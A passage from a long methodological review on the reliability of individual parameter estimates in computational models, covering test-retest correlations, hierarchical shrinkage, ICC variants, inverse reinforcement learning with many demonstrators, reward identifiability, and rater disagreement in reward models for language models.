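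This matters for the rule that noise multiplies a correlation with another variable by the square root of the reliability. Katahira and colleagues state that the rule still holds when precision is unequal. That is true for raw estimates, but not for the posterior means in their own example, where the rule gives a factor of √0.68 = 0.82 and the correct factor is √0.50 = 0.71 (assuming that the other variable is unrelated to precision). A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35, and a researcher who tried to correct it with the test-retest correlation would get only 0.43.

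Pulling estimates too strongly towards the mean raises the correlation further but makes the estimates less accurate. If the researcher sets the standard deviation of the population distribution to 0.2 instead of 1, the test-retest correlation in the even mixture rises to 0.79, almost the value for precise people alone. The average squared error also rises, from 0.50 to 0.86. Katahira and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the estimated population variance is not implausibly small, plotting everyone's standard errors, and reporting reliability both with and without shrinkage.

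Unequal precision is likely because it follows from differences in scale. When someone's choices hardly depend on the cards' learned values, it is hard to estimate how fast they learn those values. In the simulated reversal learning task, the standard error of the learning rate was larger for people with a lower scale, and shrinkage again moved the correlation towards the value for the precise group. Katahira and colleagues cite an online experiment in which about 20% of participants seemed to answer carelessly and had a lower scale. Patients with psychiatric disorders also tend to have a lower scale. A high reliability in a mixed sample may therefore hold for the healthy participants but be a poor guide to reliability among the patients. Estimating reliability separately in each group would show this.

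### Separating noise from real change

When the sessions have separate models and everyone's data are about equally precise, the test-retest correlation is the product of three correlations:

test-retest correlation = (true parameters in sessions 1 and 2) × (true and estimated parameters in session 1) × (true and estimated parameters in session 2)

The first factor is the group-level correlation, and the other two measure how much noise lowers the observed correlation. In the example above, 0.7 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.35.

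Katahira and colleagues illustrate the formula with a test-retest correlation of 0.3 and a group-level correlation of 0.74. If noise is the same in both sessions, 0.3 = 0.74 × r², so r² is 0.41 and the correlation r between true and estimated parameters is 0.64. The paper prints 0.67, which is an arithmetic slip. Noise lowers the test-retest correlation more (by a factor of 0.41) than real change does (by a factor of 0.74). Doubling the number of choices would raise the test-retest correlation to about 0.43. Preventing all real change between sessions, if that were possible, would raise it to 0.41.

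The delay-discounting results look different. Dividing 0.64 by 0.74 gives 0.86 for the discounting rate, so one session's estimates already capture roughly 86% of the true variance. For choice sensitivity, the figure is 0.54/0.73, or 74%. Both figures are rough because all four correlations are uncertain, but they suggest that a longer questionnaire would only slightly raise the discounting rate's test-retest correlation, which could not exceed 0.74 even with unlimited choices.

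The same arithmetic gives a much worse result for the flanker task. The upper end of the interval for the separate scores is 0.13, and the hierarchical estimate is 0.64. If that estimate is right, a simple score from one session captures at most about a fifth of the true variance. A high group-level correlation with a low test-retest correlation is evidence that the task measures individuals badly.

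The group-level correlation can be estimated with a joint model or with a two-step method that Katahira and colleagues tested. In the two-step method, the researcher first estimates each person's parameter and its standard error in each session, then fits a joint normal distribution to these estimates, giving less weight to the imprecise ones. In simulations where the true correlation between sessions was 0.71, the method's estimate was close to 0.71 for every mixture of people with precise and imprecise estimates. But with the reinforcement learning model, the method failed when all the simulated people had imprecise estimates, and worked fairly well once a fifth of them had precise ones. These simulations used the same model to generate and analyse the choices, whereas real choices may not follow the model used to analyse them.

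### Changes between sessions and forms of the ICC

Real change has two sources. Some changes affect everyone, such as improvement with practice, and others are specific to a person, such as being tired on the day of the second session. Katahira and colleagues write an estimate as

estimate = person's baseline + shared shift + person's deviation in that session + estimation noise

The common forms of the ICC differ in which of these terms they count as error. The consistency ICC ignores the shared shift:

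consistency ICC = baseline variance / (baseline variance + deviation variance + noise variance)

The agreement ICC adds the variance of the shared shift to the denominator. Suppose the baselines have a variance of 1, the deviations 0.25 and the noise 0.75, and everyone scores one point higher the second time. The consistency ICC is 1/2 = 0.5. A one-point shift between two sessions has a variance of 0.5, so the agreement ICC is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The group-level correlation leaves out both the shift and the noise, so it is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

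Agreement matters if a clinician compares a patient's score with a fixed threshold. Consistency or an ordinary correlation is enough for ranking people or correlating their scores with something else. Consistency and correlation can differ when a separate hierarchical model for each session shrinks one session's estimates more than the other's. If the second session's estimates have half the standard deviation of the first's, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a consistency ICC of 0.4. None of these measures separates a person's temporary deviation from estimation noise, which is why the three-factor formula is useful.

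Practice can also reduce the stable differences themselves. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which people learn from wins and losses when to press a key and when to do nothing. People find it easier to act for a reward than to hold still for one, and the model measures the strength of this bias. In the first experiment, 103 people played up to four times within a month. They chose correctly in 85% of trials in the first session and almost always afterwards, probably because they had worked out the game's structure. Since most people scored near the maximum, their choices differed little, and the rank correlation between sessions for the tendency to act for rewards was only 0.40.

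For a second experiment with 110 people, Zorowitz and colleagues redesigned the game so that its structure no longer gave the answers away. The reliability estimates for the model's parameters then ranged from 0.696 to 0.989. Their hierarchical model splits each person's parameter into a stable part and a difference between sessions, and gives each session its own group mean:

session 1 = group mean 1 + stable part − difference

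session 2 = group mean 2 + stable part + difference

The ICC in this model is the variance of the stable parts divided by the combined variance of the stable parts and the differences. It excludes estimation noise and any practice effects that everyone shares, which the group means absorb. A value of 0.989 means that people's true parameters hardly changed relative to one another, although one session might still measure them imprecisely.

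### Which correlation a theory needs

Researchers who favour hierarchical models can reply that the noise comes from the questionnaire, not the person. A theory of impatience is about how impatient people are, so the group-level correlation is the relevant one. This reply is convincing when the question is whether a preference is a lasting trait, because with simple scores a stable trait measured badly looks the same as an unstable one.

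It also explains an apparent conflict between the studies. Waltmann and colleagues conclude from their simulations that simple averages substantially underestimate reliability and that the variances in the joint model give about the right value. They used the correlation they had set between people's true values in the two sessions as the correct answer, so an estimate of the group-level correlation was bound to do best. If they had instead used how closely one session's scores reproduce another's, the simple averages would have been accurate. Katahira and colleagues use "reliability" in this second sense and object to calling the group-level correlation by the same name.

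A joint model doesn't always produce high correlations. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* (2026) reports group-level correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 for the general quality of the evidence on which people base their responses in tasks like the Stroop task. The accuracy of an estimate also depends on the model of noise behind it. For the implicit association test, the same set of responses gave estimates from 0.57 to 0.83 under three different assumptions about response times. The interval for the Stroop effect runs from 0.46 to 1.00, so those data fit both a moderately stable trait and a perfectly stable one.

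The benefit also disappears when researchers extract each person's estimates and analyse them outside the model. Haines and colleagues concede that parameters extracted this way can't be expected to correlate better with other measures. Researchers have to include the other measure in the same model, which can then estimate its correlation with the true parameter directly. Pike, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks*, make the same point about clinical trials. If a trial's analysis uses one number per patient, the ordinary test-retest correlation limits what it can detect, however high the group-level correlation is.

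A single patient may have no group to pool with. Waltmann and colleagues suggest collecting a reference sample whose population distribution could serve as a prior. This would make the patient's estimate more accurate on average, but much of the gain would come from moving the estimate towards the typical value.

### Trial numbers and signal-to-noise ratios

More informative choices improve both the group-level estimate and the individual ones. To plan how many are needed, recent studies use a signal-to-noise ratio γ, the standard deviation of true effects between people divided by the standard deviation of a single response around a person's own average. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, apply it to the tendency to believe statements more after seeing them before. A person's effect is the difference between the average ratings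 of repeated and new statements. With L statements of each kind, the noise variance of this difference is twice the variance of a single rating divided by L, so

reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Unlike the reliability, γ does not depend on the number of trials. In the 32 studies that Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.81 with a median of 0.41, and the median expected reliability was 0.62. *Attentional control data collection* (2025) puts the median for attention tasks, including Stroop and flanker tasks, at only 0.12. Solving the formula for L shows what this means for an experiment:

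| Signal-to-noise ratio | Reliability with 50 trials per condition | Trials per condition for a reliability of 0.75 | Trials per condition for a reliability of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.26 | about 420 | about 1,250 |
| 0.41 | 0.81 | about 36 | about 107 |
| 0.61 | 0.90 | about 16 | about 48 |

Hedge and colleagues used 240 trials per condition in their Stroop task. With that many trials, a ratio of 0.12 would give a reliability of 0.63, close to the 0.60 and 0.66 they found.

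Recruiting more people does not solve the problem. If a measure has a reliability of 0.2 and its true correlation with some perfectly measured trait is 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.22. With 2,000 people, the 95% interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.27, which is narrow but excludes the true value. Zajdler and Schnuerch warn that large samples with few trials make researchers more confident in such results.

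Changing the task can help much more. In one reanalysed experiment, γ was 0.61 for participants who had first sorted the statements into categories and 0.04 for those who had first judged whether the statements were true. The noise was almost the same in both groups. Judging truth first had removed nearly all the differences between people, so no statistical method could have recovered them.

Better statistical models have done less well by this standard. Donzallaz, Böhm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the reliability of individual differences for various measurement models*, compared simple and more sophisticated models of responses in four Stroop data sets, and the sophisticated ones improved the signal-to-noise ratio in only one. Haines and colleagues report large increases in reliability, but much of that increase comes from taking the noise out of the calculation, whereas a signal-to-noise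 ratio still includes it.

### Predicting the next session

The most direct way to test whether a model captures anything about individuals is to predict each person's behavior in a later session, once from their own estimates and once from the group average. If the group average predicts just as well, the individual estimates are of little use for prediction, whatever their correlation. Pike and colleagues ran this test on 58 people who completed two tasks twice, at least two weeks apart. One was a version of the go/no-go game. In the other, people learned to press one key for a large circle and another for a small one, with different rewards, and then responded to circles of exactly medium size.

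Individual estimates predicted choices in the other session better than chance in both tasks. But they predicted better than the group average in only one of four comparisons, which used estimates from the second session of the go/no-go game to predict choices in the first. In the other three, the difference was not statistically significant. With 58 people, these results do not show that individual estimates are useless. Pike and colleagues also scored the predictions by the average probability of the actual choices, which can favour one set of predictions because it is overconfident. For the repeated lottery choices, a person's own hierarchical estimates in the TAX model did predict slightly better than the group average.

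A short calculation shows why the group average is hard to beat. Let the true parameters have a variance of B in both sessions and a group-level correlation of r, and let λ be the shrinkage multiplier in the first session. If the researcher uses the posterior mean from the first session as a guess for the second, the average squared error is

B · [1 + λ · (1 − 2r)]

Guessing the group mean for everyone gives an error of B, so the estimate from a person's own first session is better only if r is above one half, however many choices that session contained. Ordinary shrinkage allows for noise but not for the fact that the person's preferences may have changed.

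Multiplying the deviation from the mean by r as well as by λ corrects this. The error becomes B · (1 − r²λ), which is below B whenever r and λ are both nonzero. For example, with λ = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the error is 1.10 times B for the ordinary posterior mean and 0.92 times B for the corrected estimate. The group-level correlation therefore determines how much weight yesterday's estimate should get in predicting today's value, although it does not measure how precisely any one person's preference is estimated.

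## Inverse reinforcement learning with many demonstrators

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided which questions people answered. In inverse reinforcement learning, people partly choose their own questions, because each action determines the situation they face next. How precisely a researcher can measure one of a person's tastes therefore depends on that person's other tastes. Suppose drivers meet a toll booth only if they turn left. Over 50 trips, a driver who turns left 90% of the time decides whether to pay the toll 45 times, and one who turns left 10% of the time decides five times. If both pay half the time, the standard errors of their weights on the toll are 0.30 and 0.89. With a between-person variance of 1, a hierarchical model would keep 92% of the first driver's deviation from the mean but only 56% of the second's.

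Sequences of choices also contain evidence that isolated choices lack. A driver who puts up with a dull road to reach the coast reveals, before she arrives, that she likes the coast. But the researcher has to infer both what she finds rewarding and how she plans, and many combinations of the two lead to the same actions.

### A population of reward functions

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) introduced the hierarchical approach to this problem. It extended the single-demonstrator model from their *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011).

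In the hierarchical model, each demonstrator n has a reward function and an inverse temperature c(n), the term for scale in reward models. Both come from population distributions whose unknown parameters have their own priors. The demonstrator chooses actions by the softmax rule, with c(n) in place of 1/σ. The model allows for mistakes in the current action, but it calculates each action's long-run value by assuming that all later actions will be optimal.

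A reward function here is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each state, that add up to 1. The population distribution over these lists is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for shares of a total. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf chose it partly to separate the reward from c, since doubling every reward would otherwise have the same effect as doubling c.

The mathematics is the same whether the demonstrations come from different people doing the same task or from one expert doing several tasks. This generality makes differences between people harder to measure. If each person provides one demonstration, the estimated population variance combines lasting differences in taste with differences in what people happened to want that day. For example, two drivers may appear to have different preferences because one was going to the gym and the other to the bakery, even if their preferences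 over a week are identical.

### Sampling from the posterior

In the simplest estimation method, a computer draws a population distribution from its prior, and then a reward and a value of c for each demonstrator. It solves each demonstrator's decision problem to find the action probabilities, and multiplies the probabilities of all the actions that the demonstrators took. After many rounds, it averages the drawn rewards, weighting each round in proportion to this product. The product can leave out the probabilities of the observed moves from state to state, because they are the same for every reward once the actions are known.

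Most rounds contribute almost nothing. If one random reward in ten suits a given demonstrator, only one round in 10²⁰ suits 20 demonstrators at once. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler avoids much of this waste by keeping a current set of rewards and proposing changes to it. When the proposals come from the prior, the probability of accepting one is

min(1, probability of the actions under the proposal / probability under the current rewards)

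so the sampler spends most of its time among rewards that explain the actions well. In a comparison on a small task, a single chain of this kind did slightly better than drawing from the prior.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf thought the softmax rule hard to justify and proposed an alternative that starts from how close to optimal people are. Their method first infers plausible policies (rules for choosing actions) from the demonstration alone, then calculates how much value each policy loses compared with the best one under each candidate reward. It gives more probability to rewards under which the loss is small. It needed far fewer samples when demonstrations were long. However, a reward that is the same in every state makes all policies optimal, so the demonstrator's actions can never rule it out.

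They also proved a bound on the error of this method for a finite set of candidate rewards between 0 and 1. With K sampled policies, the expected largest error in the value of a state is at most

(2 + ½ · √(ln K)) / ((1 − γ) · √K)

For γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, this is 0.70, compared with a largest possible state value of 20. The bound covers only the error from using a limited number of samples. If a demonstration gives little information about someone's reward, drawing more samples doesn't add any.

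### What the simulations tested

All the demonstrators in the experiments were simulated. One experiment used a chain of states whose rewards varied between tasks, and compared the hierarchical model with a method that copies the demonstrator's behaviour. With the total fixed at ten demonstrations, the hierarchical model's advantage grew as the number of tasks rose from one to ten.

A second experiment used randomly generated decision problems. Each demonstrator had a different reward drawn from a common Dirichlet population, chose actions by the softmax rule with c between 2 and 8, and gave one 50-step demonstration. The baselines were three earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms and a "flat" version of the model in which all demonstrators share one reward. With 20 demonstrators, the flat version found policies that earned more than the demonstrators' own, and the hierarchical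 version did better still. Its advantage increased with the number of demonstrators, while the flat version slowly got worse.

This shows that assuming a common reward is harmful when rewards differ. It is weaker evidence that sharing information between people helps, because the flat version pools everyone completely. Fitting the same model to each demonstrator separately would have been a better baseline, since comparing it with the hierarchical version would isolate the effect of shrinkage. The simulated population also had the shape that the model assumes.

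The experiments measured how much value the inferred policies lost under the true rewards. A model can do well on this measure with the wrong rewards if they lead to good actions. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf did not compare the estimated population variance with the true variance, so their results do not show whether the model correctly separates real differences in preferences from noise.

### Sorting demonstrators into types

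*Apprenticeship learning about multiple intentions* (Babes et al., 2011) proposed a latent-class approach. The researcher chooses the number of reward functions, and the expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates them and sorts the demonstrations among them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed the need to choose the number in advance by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of reward functions.

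Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built on this model and give the rule for reassigning one demonstration while all the others stay where they are:

P(join type k) ∝ (number of other demonstrations in k) · P(actions | reward of k)

P(start a new type) ∝ α · P(actions | newly drawn reward)

The parameter α controls how readily new types appear. Katupilla and Lakshminath set it to 5, which makes the prior mean number of types 5/5 + 5/6 + … + 5/24, or about 8.5, for 20 demonstrations. For 2,000 demonstrations it is about 30. The observed actions can outweigh the prior, but the estimated number of types always depends partly on it. As with the latent-class models of risk-taking, a smooth distribution of rewards can also produce several estimated types.

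They tested the method on a simulated grid of 100 cells containing coloured objects. Ten demonstrations came from an agent that liked red and disliked blue, and ten from an agent with the opposite tastes. After 500 rounds of sampling, the method found two types and sorted all 20 demonstrations correctly. In a separate check with the same settings, it had found three types after 300 rounds, and its sorting scored 0.46 for agreement with the true types, where random sorting scores 0 and perfect sorting scores 1.

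The inferred rewards were much less accurate than the sorting, so it is evidently possible to tell two groups apart by their behaviour without knowing what either group wants. Katupilla and Lakshminath rescaled the true and inferred weights to length one and measured the distance between them, which is 0 for identical weights and 1.41 for unrelated ones. The average distance was 1.36, slightly worse than the 1.19 from a standard method that fits a single reward to everybody. Katupilla and Lakshminath say they recovered the important weights accurately, but that is hard to reconcile with a distance so close to 1.41.

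One reason may be that the default grid contained no blue objects. The agent meant to like blue could only avoid red, so its weight on blue had no effect on its behaviour. When a third type was added, agreement with the true groups fell to 0.58, and it was only 0.48 even in a grid that contained all the relevant colours. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the types have to behave differently in the particular environment, which different reward weights do not guarantee.

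### Different rewards for the same behaviour

The problem does not go away when every object is present. Suppose that Dina and Erik each spend their days moving between a café and a park. In every period they can stay where they are or go to the other place, and they discount the future by γ = 0.9. The table gives two sets of rewards:

| Place and action | Dina's reward | Erik's reward |
|---|---|---|
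| In the café, stay | 0 | 1 |
| In the café, go to the park | 0 | 10 |
| In the park, stay | 0 | 0 |
| In the park, go to the café | 0 | −9 |

Dina is indifferent to everything, so she chooses at random. Erik also chooses at random, although he seems to have strong feelings about the café, which he enjoys a little, hates entering and loves leaving. If he leaves the café, he gets 10 now. If he stays, he gets 1 now and can still collect the 10 in the next period, which is worth 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 in total. Entering the café gives him −9 now and lets him leave later, which is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9, so the two cancel.

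To construct such examples, pick any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Φ(s′)

This is called potential-based shaping. In the example, Φ is 10 for the café and 0 for the park. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that behaviour stays the same. The new long-run values are Q(s, a) + Φ(s), because the new reward subtracts Φ(s′) for the next state, but that state's value adds it back. Every action in state s therefore gains the same Φ(s), which cancels in the softmax rule.

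Conversely, economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that if two rewards produce the same choice probabilities under the same transitions and discount factor, they must differ by a shaping term. So even with unlimited data on one person's behaviour, a researcher can determine that person's reward only up to an arbitrary number for each state.

In a study of individual differences, this adds a third component of variance to real differences and estimation noise. If everyone in a population is identical but an algorithm describes half of them as Dina and half as Erik, perhaps because of different starting values, the estimated reward for leaving the café has a variance of 25 across people, which more data would not reduce.

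These differences can still matter because, as Rawat and Rust emphasise, rewards that are equivalent in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Suppose the café door begins to stick, so that half of all attempts to leave fail, and Erik gets his reward of 10 for trying, whether or not he succeeds. Dina would still try to leave half the time, but Erik would now try 96% of the time. A researcher can't tell from the original behaviour which of them is being observed, but would need to know to predict what happens after the door begins to stick.

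### Normalisations and what they assume about people

Economists usually solve the problem by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. If staying put has a reward of 0 in both places, Erik's description is no longer allowed, and the only remaining one is Dina's. Kang shows how the other rewards follow. With an anchor reward of 0 and σ = 1, the value of each state satisfies

V(s) = γ · (expected V in the next state after the anchor action) − ln P(anchor action | s)

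Dina stays half the time, so V = 0.9 · V + 0.69 in both places, and V is 6.9. The anchor action has a long-run value of 0.9 · 6.9 = 6.2. Ratios of choice probabilities give the differences in long-run value between actions. Dina chooses the two actions equally often, so the difference is zero, and going to the other place also has a long-run value of 6.2. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves a reward of 0.

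Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which behaviour the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the choices perfectly. Both are right, but comparing rewards between people requires the anchor to be correct for each person. Setting the reward for staying to zero for both Dina and Erik assumes that they feel the same about staying. If Erik enjoys the café, his enjoyment will show up in the estimated rewards for other actions. Similarly, using money as the common standard for comparing consistency works only if everyone values a dollar equally.

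Some anchors are more plausible than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues model people reading serialised fiction and set the reward for quitting a story to zero. But readers probably differ in what else they could do with their time.

Machine-learning researchers more often assume that rewards depend only on the state. That also excludes Erik's description, since his reward depends on what he does in the café. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains one network to imitate real behaviour and another to tell the imitation from the real thing, relies on this assumption to separate rewards from shaping terms. According to Kang, the separation also requires that the outcome of each action is certain, that the states are sufficiently connected and that training reaches its exact optimum.

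The rewards in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model depend only on the state and add up to 1, but this does not fully separate them from c. Suppose a demonstrator has c = 2 and a reward of 0.6 in one of five states and 0.1 in each of the others. Adding 0.2 to every reward does not change which actions are better, and dividing by 2 makes the total 1 again, which gives 0.4 in the favourite state and 0.15 in each of the others. Doubling c to 4 offsets the division, so a second demonstrator with these values behaves exactly like the first. The first seems to have stronger preferences and to follow them less closely, but only the population distributions can distinguish the two descriptions.

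The most convincing solution is to observe people under different conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. We could tell Dina and Erik apart by watching them before and after the door started sticking.

### A weight that no demonstration tests

Many studies avoid shaping by writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few recorded features. A simpler problem can still arise, like the one with the missing blue objects. Suppose drivers differ in how much they dislike traffic and hills, but all the recorded trips took place in a flat town. Any weight on hills predicts the same actions, so the trips provide no information about that weight.

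A weight is untested in this sense only if no available action would have changed the outcome. If a hilly short cut had been available and a driver had never taken it, that would have been evidence that she disliked hills.

Assume that both weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in the population, and that the trips measure each driver's weight on traffic with a noise variance of 0.25. The shrinkage multiplier for traffic is then λ = 1/1.25 = 0.8. If r is the correlation between the two weights in the population distribution, and b is a driver's inferred weight on traffic, her posterior mean for hills is

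1 + r · λ · (b − 1)

and her posterior variance is 1 − r² · λ. The table gives the posterior means for three drivers:

| Inferred weight on traffic | Traffic | Hills, r = 0 | Hills, r = 0.75 | Hills, r = −0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | −0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

With r = 0, every driver's posterior distribution for hills is the population distribution. All the posterior means are 1, so a researcher who plotted them would see no differences, although the real variance could be large. The model is not wrong, because it also gives each driver's weight a standard deviation of 1. But if nobody ever drove on a hill, that standard deviation comes from the prior, and it would have been 2 if the researcher had assumed 2.

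With r = 0.75, the drivers appear to differ in their dislike of hills, and the posterior means have a variance of 0.45. Each posterior mean is a scaled-down copy of the driver's weight on traffic. Setting r = −0.75 reverses the order of the drivers. All three versions of the model fit the recorded trips equally well, so a likelihood ratio test or a comparison of BIC values cannot distinguish between them.

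The usual checks on individual estimates fail too. Suppose the same drivers make another set of trips in the flat town. The posterior means for hills will have a test-retest correlation of 0.80, the same as for traffic, even though none of the trips included a hill. Predictions of held-out trips will also be as good as before.

Copying is reasonable if other data support the correlation, such as data from other drivers who have driven both in traffic and on hills. If the true correlation is 0.75, the copied weights have an average squared error of 0.55, compared with 1 for giving everybody the mean. But if the true correlation is zero, the error is 1.45, which is worse than making no individual estimates.

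A model can include a correlation that nobody chose, for example when it requires each person's rewards to add up to 1. Suppose the data show that one of three states has a reward of 0.8 for one person and 0.2 for another. The two untested states must then share 0.2 for the first person and 0.8 for the second. Under a symmetric Dirichlet prior, each untested state has an expected reward of 0.1 for the first person and 0.4 for the second, although nothing either person did supports that difference.

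### Types in dynamic discrete choice

Economists have worked on a closely related problem for longer, in models of careers, retirement and repeated purchases. Chen and colleagues, whose fast method for fitting types to cola purchases was described earlier, trace it to James Heckman's 1981 distinction between two reasons people repeat their choices. A household may keep buying a brand because it has always liked that brand, or because buying it once made the next purchase more attractive. A temporary discount can have lasting effects only in the second case.

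Much of the estimated variation can depend on how a model treats such persistence. In a 1997 study of young men's careers that Chen and colleagues cite, unobserved differences between types account for 90% of the variance in lifetime utility.

Economists have also worked out when choices can reveal the types at all. Suppose there are two types, and each takes some action with its own constant probability. The model has three unknowns: the share of one type and the two probabilities. Since t choices per person determine t moments of the distribution, at least three choices per person are necessary. In 2009, Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu proved more generally that three periods are enough if types do not affect how states change, the observed states take at least as many values as there are types, and the types respond differently enough to changes in state. If past choices also influence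 current ones, six periods can be enough, provided the rules governing behaviour stay the same over time.

*Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) extends the result to people who make two kinds of decision at once, such as whether to work and how much to spend, and lets their behaviour change over time. This more complicated behaviour needs longer records, with more than six observations per person.

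A demonstration of 50 steps easily meets these requirements for length. The requirement of different responses is harder to meet, and Katupilla and Lakshminath's three types seem to have violated it. The theorems also assume a very large number of people. They concern the population, so six observations may reveal that a type exists and how common it is without showing which individuals belong to it.

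Moreover, these results identify each type's choice probabilities, not its reward. Recovering rewards from these probabilities still requires an anchor or another normalisation. Economists thus need one set of assumptions to show that people behave differently and another to determine how their rewards differ. Work on inverse reinforcement learning often estimates both differences in one step, which makes it harder to see which assumption produces an apparent difference in rewards.

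### What recent studies report about individuals

Many purposes don't require a separate reward function for each person. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million trips in Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation by Islam (2026), uses expectation-maximisation to cluster 53 students' demonstrations on a tutoring system. Its main test is also how well it predicts behaviour. A model with several reward functions predicted students' decisions about how to study more accurately than the alternatives did. That is good evidence that the students' strategies differed, at least on that occasion, but clusters can predict well without corresponding to different rewards.

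In animal studies, researchers can also record brain signals, which provide independent evidence about inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from mice exploring an arena and compares them with the animals' dopamine levels. The correlation is around 0.3 when all mice and trajectories are pooled. This supports the inferred rewards in general, but a pooled correlation could arise even if every mouse had the same reward function. The method also estimates a distribution for the reward, which describes how much the reward itself varies from moment to moment, not the uncertainty about each mouse.

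Rewards may also change while an animal is acting. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) estimates reward weights that vary over time, and checks them by plotting the inferred rewards in its simpler experiments. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides observations into groups, each with its own simple reward. With such models, two groups of actions may come from two animals, or from one animal that looked first for food and then for shelter. Distinguishing these cases requires a model with separate terms for the animal and the moment.

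*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring individual differences. The team recorded 52 people crossing simulated streets and analysed existing data on 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. In their model, how far ahead a person looks can vary with the situation. On episodes held out of training, it predicted 65% of actions in the street task and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard adversarial method. One measure of how far ahead people looked correlated with self-reported anxiety, and another with motor impulsivity.

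Kim and colleagues report an intraclass correlation (ICC), but it measures agreement between three training runs on the same recordings. Chance features of a person's behaviour are the same in each run, so the estimation noise they cause counts as a stable difference between people. Suppose that real differences and estimation noise each have a variance of 1, and that random variation in training adds a variance of 0.1 to each run. The average of three runs would then have an ICC of 2/(2 + 0.1/3) = 0.98. If the same people came back for another session, the correlation between sessions would be only 1/(2 + 0.1/3) = 0.49. Kim and colleagues also used this ICC to decide how long to train part of the model, which favours settings that give repeatable results, whether or not those results are accurate.

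The correlations with anxiety and impulsivity are better evidence that the measures capture something about individuals, because pure noise would not correlate with questionnaire scores. It is less clear whether the measures capture foresight. A pedestrian who waits for a large gap may be looking further ahead, or may dislike the risk of a collision more.

None of these results compares the same individual's inferred rewards across separate sessions. That comparison would show how much of the variation is noise, but it would not reveal a weight that the model had copied from another, since the drivers' weights on hills were as repeatable as their weights on traffic. Finding out whether the differences in hill weights are real requires observing the drivers in a town with hills.

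## People who rate the answers of language models

Developers of language models also infer rewards from choices. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. After some initial training on answers written by people, the developer fits a reward model to the raters' comparisons and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that earn a high reward. In one example, models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater preferred the second answer.

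The standard reward model is a logit with two options:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

The reward r(a) is typically a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of features that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer. The weights are the same for everyone, which treats all raters as having the same preferences.

Most raters provide too few comparisons to check this assumption person by person. PRISM, a public data set, contains ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses 42,306 comparisons built from PRISM, about 28 per person, and describes each answer by 2,048 features. Those 28 comparisons carry less information than 28 independent ones would, because the researchers derived them from raters' scores. Someone who scores four answers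 to one prompt contributes up to six pairs, and misjudging one answer affects three of them.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that raters split their votes on many pairs of answers in recent data sets, and that developers usually replace these votes with the majority's choice. Keeping the votes helps only partly, because the standard model doesn't distinguish raters who found the answers nearly equal from raters who hold firm and opposite views. If 70% of raters prefer answer A, the model gives A an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in both cases.

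### Asking the same rater twice

When 70% of votes favour A, two votes from different raters conflict with probability 2 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.42. Suppose that a rater who sees the same pair again contradicts her first vote with probability 0.20. If votes for A count as +1 and votes for B as −1, the between-person variance is the variance of the raters' own average votes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that it equals twice the gap between the two rates:

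between-person variance = 2 · (0.42 − 0.20) = 0.44

The total variance of a vote is twice the conflict rate between raters, or 0.84. Dividing one by the other gives the ICC of a single vote:

ICC = 1 − (self-contradiction rate / conflict rate between raters) = 1 − 0.20/0.42 = 0.52

In this example, just over half of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between raters, and the rest reflects inconsistency in each rater's own votes. With only one anonymous vote per rater, the between-person variance could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

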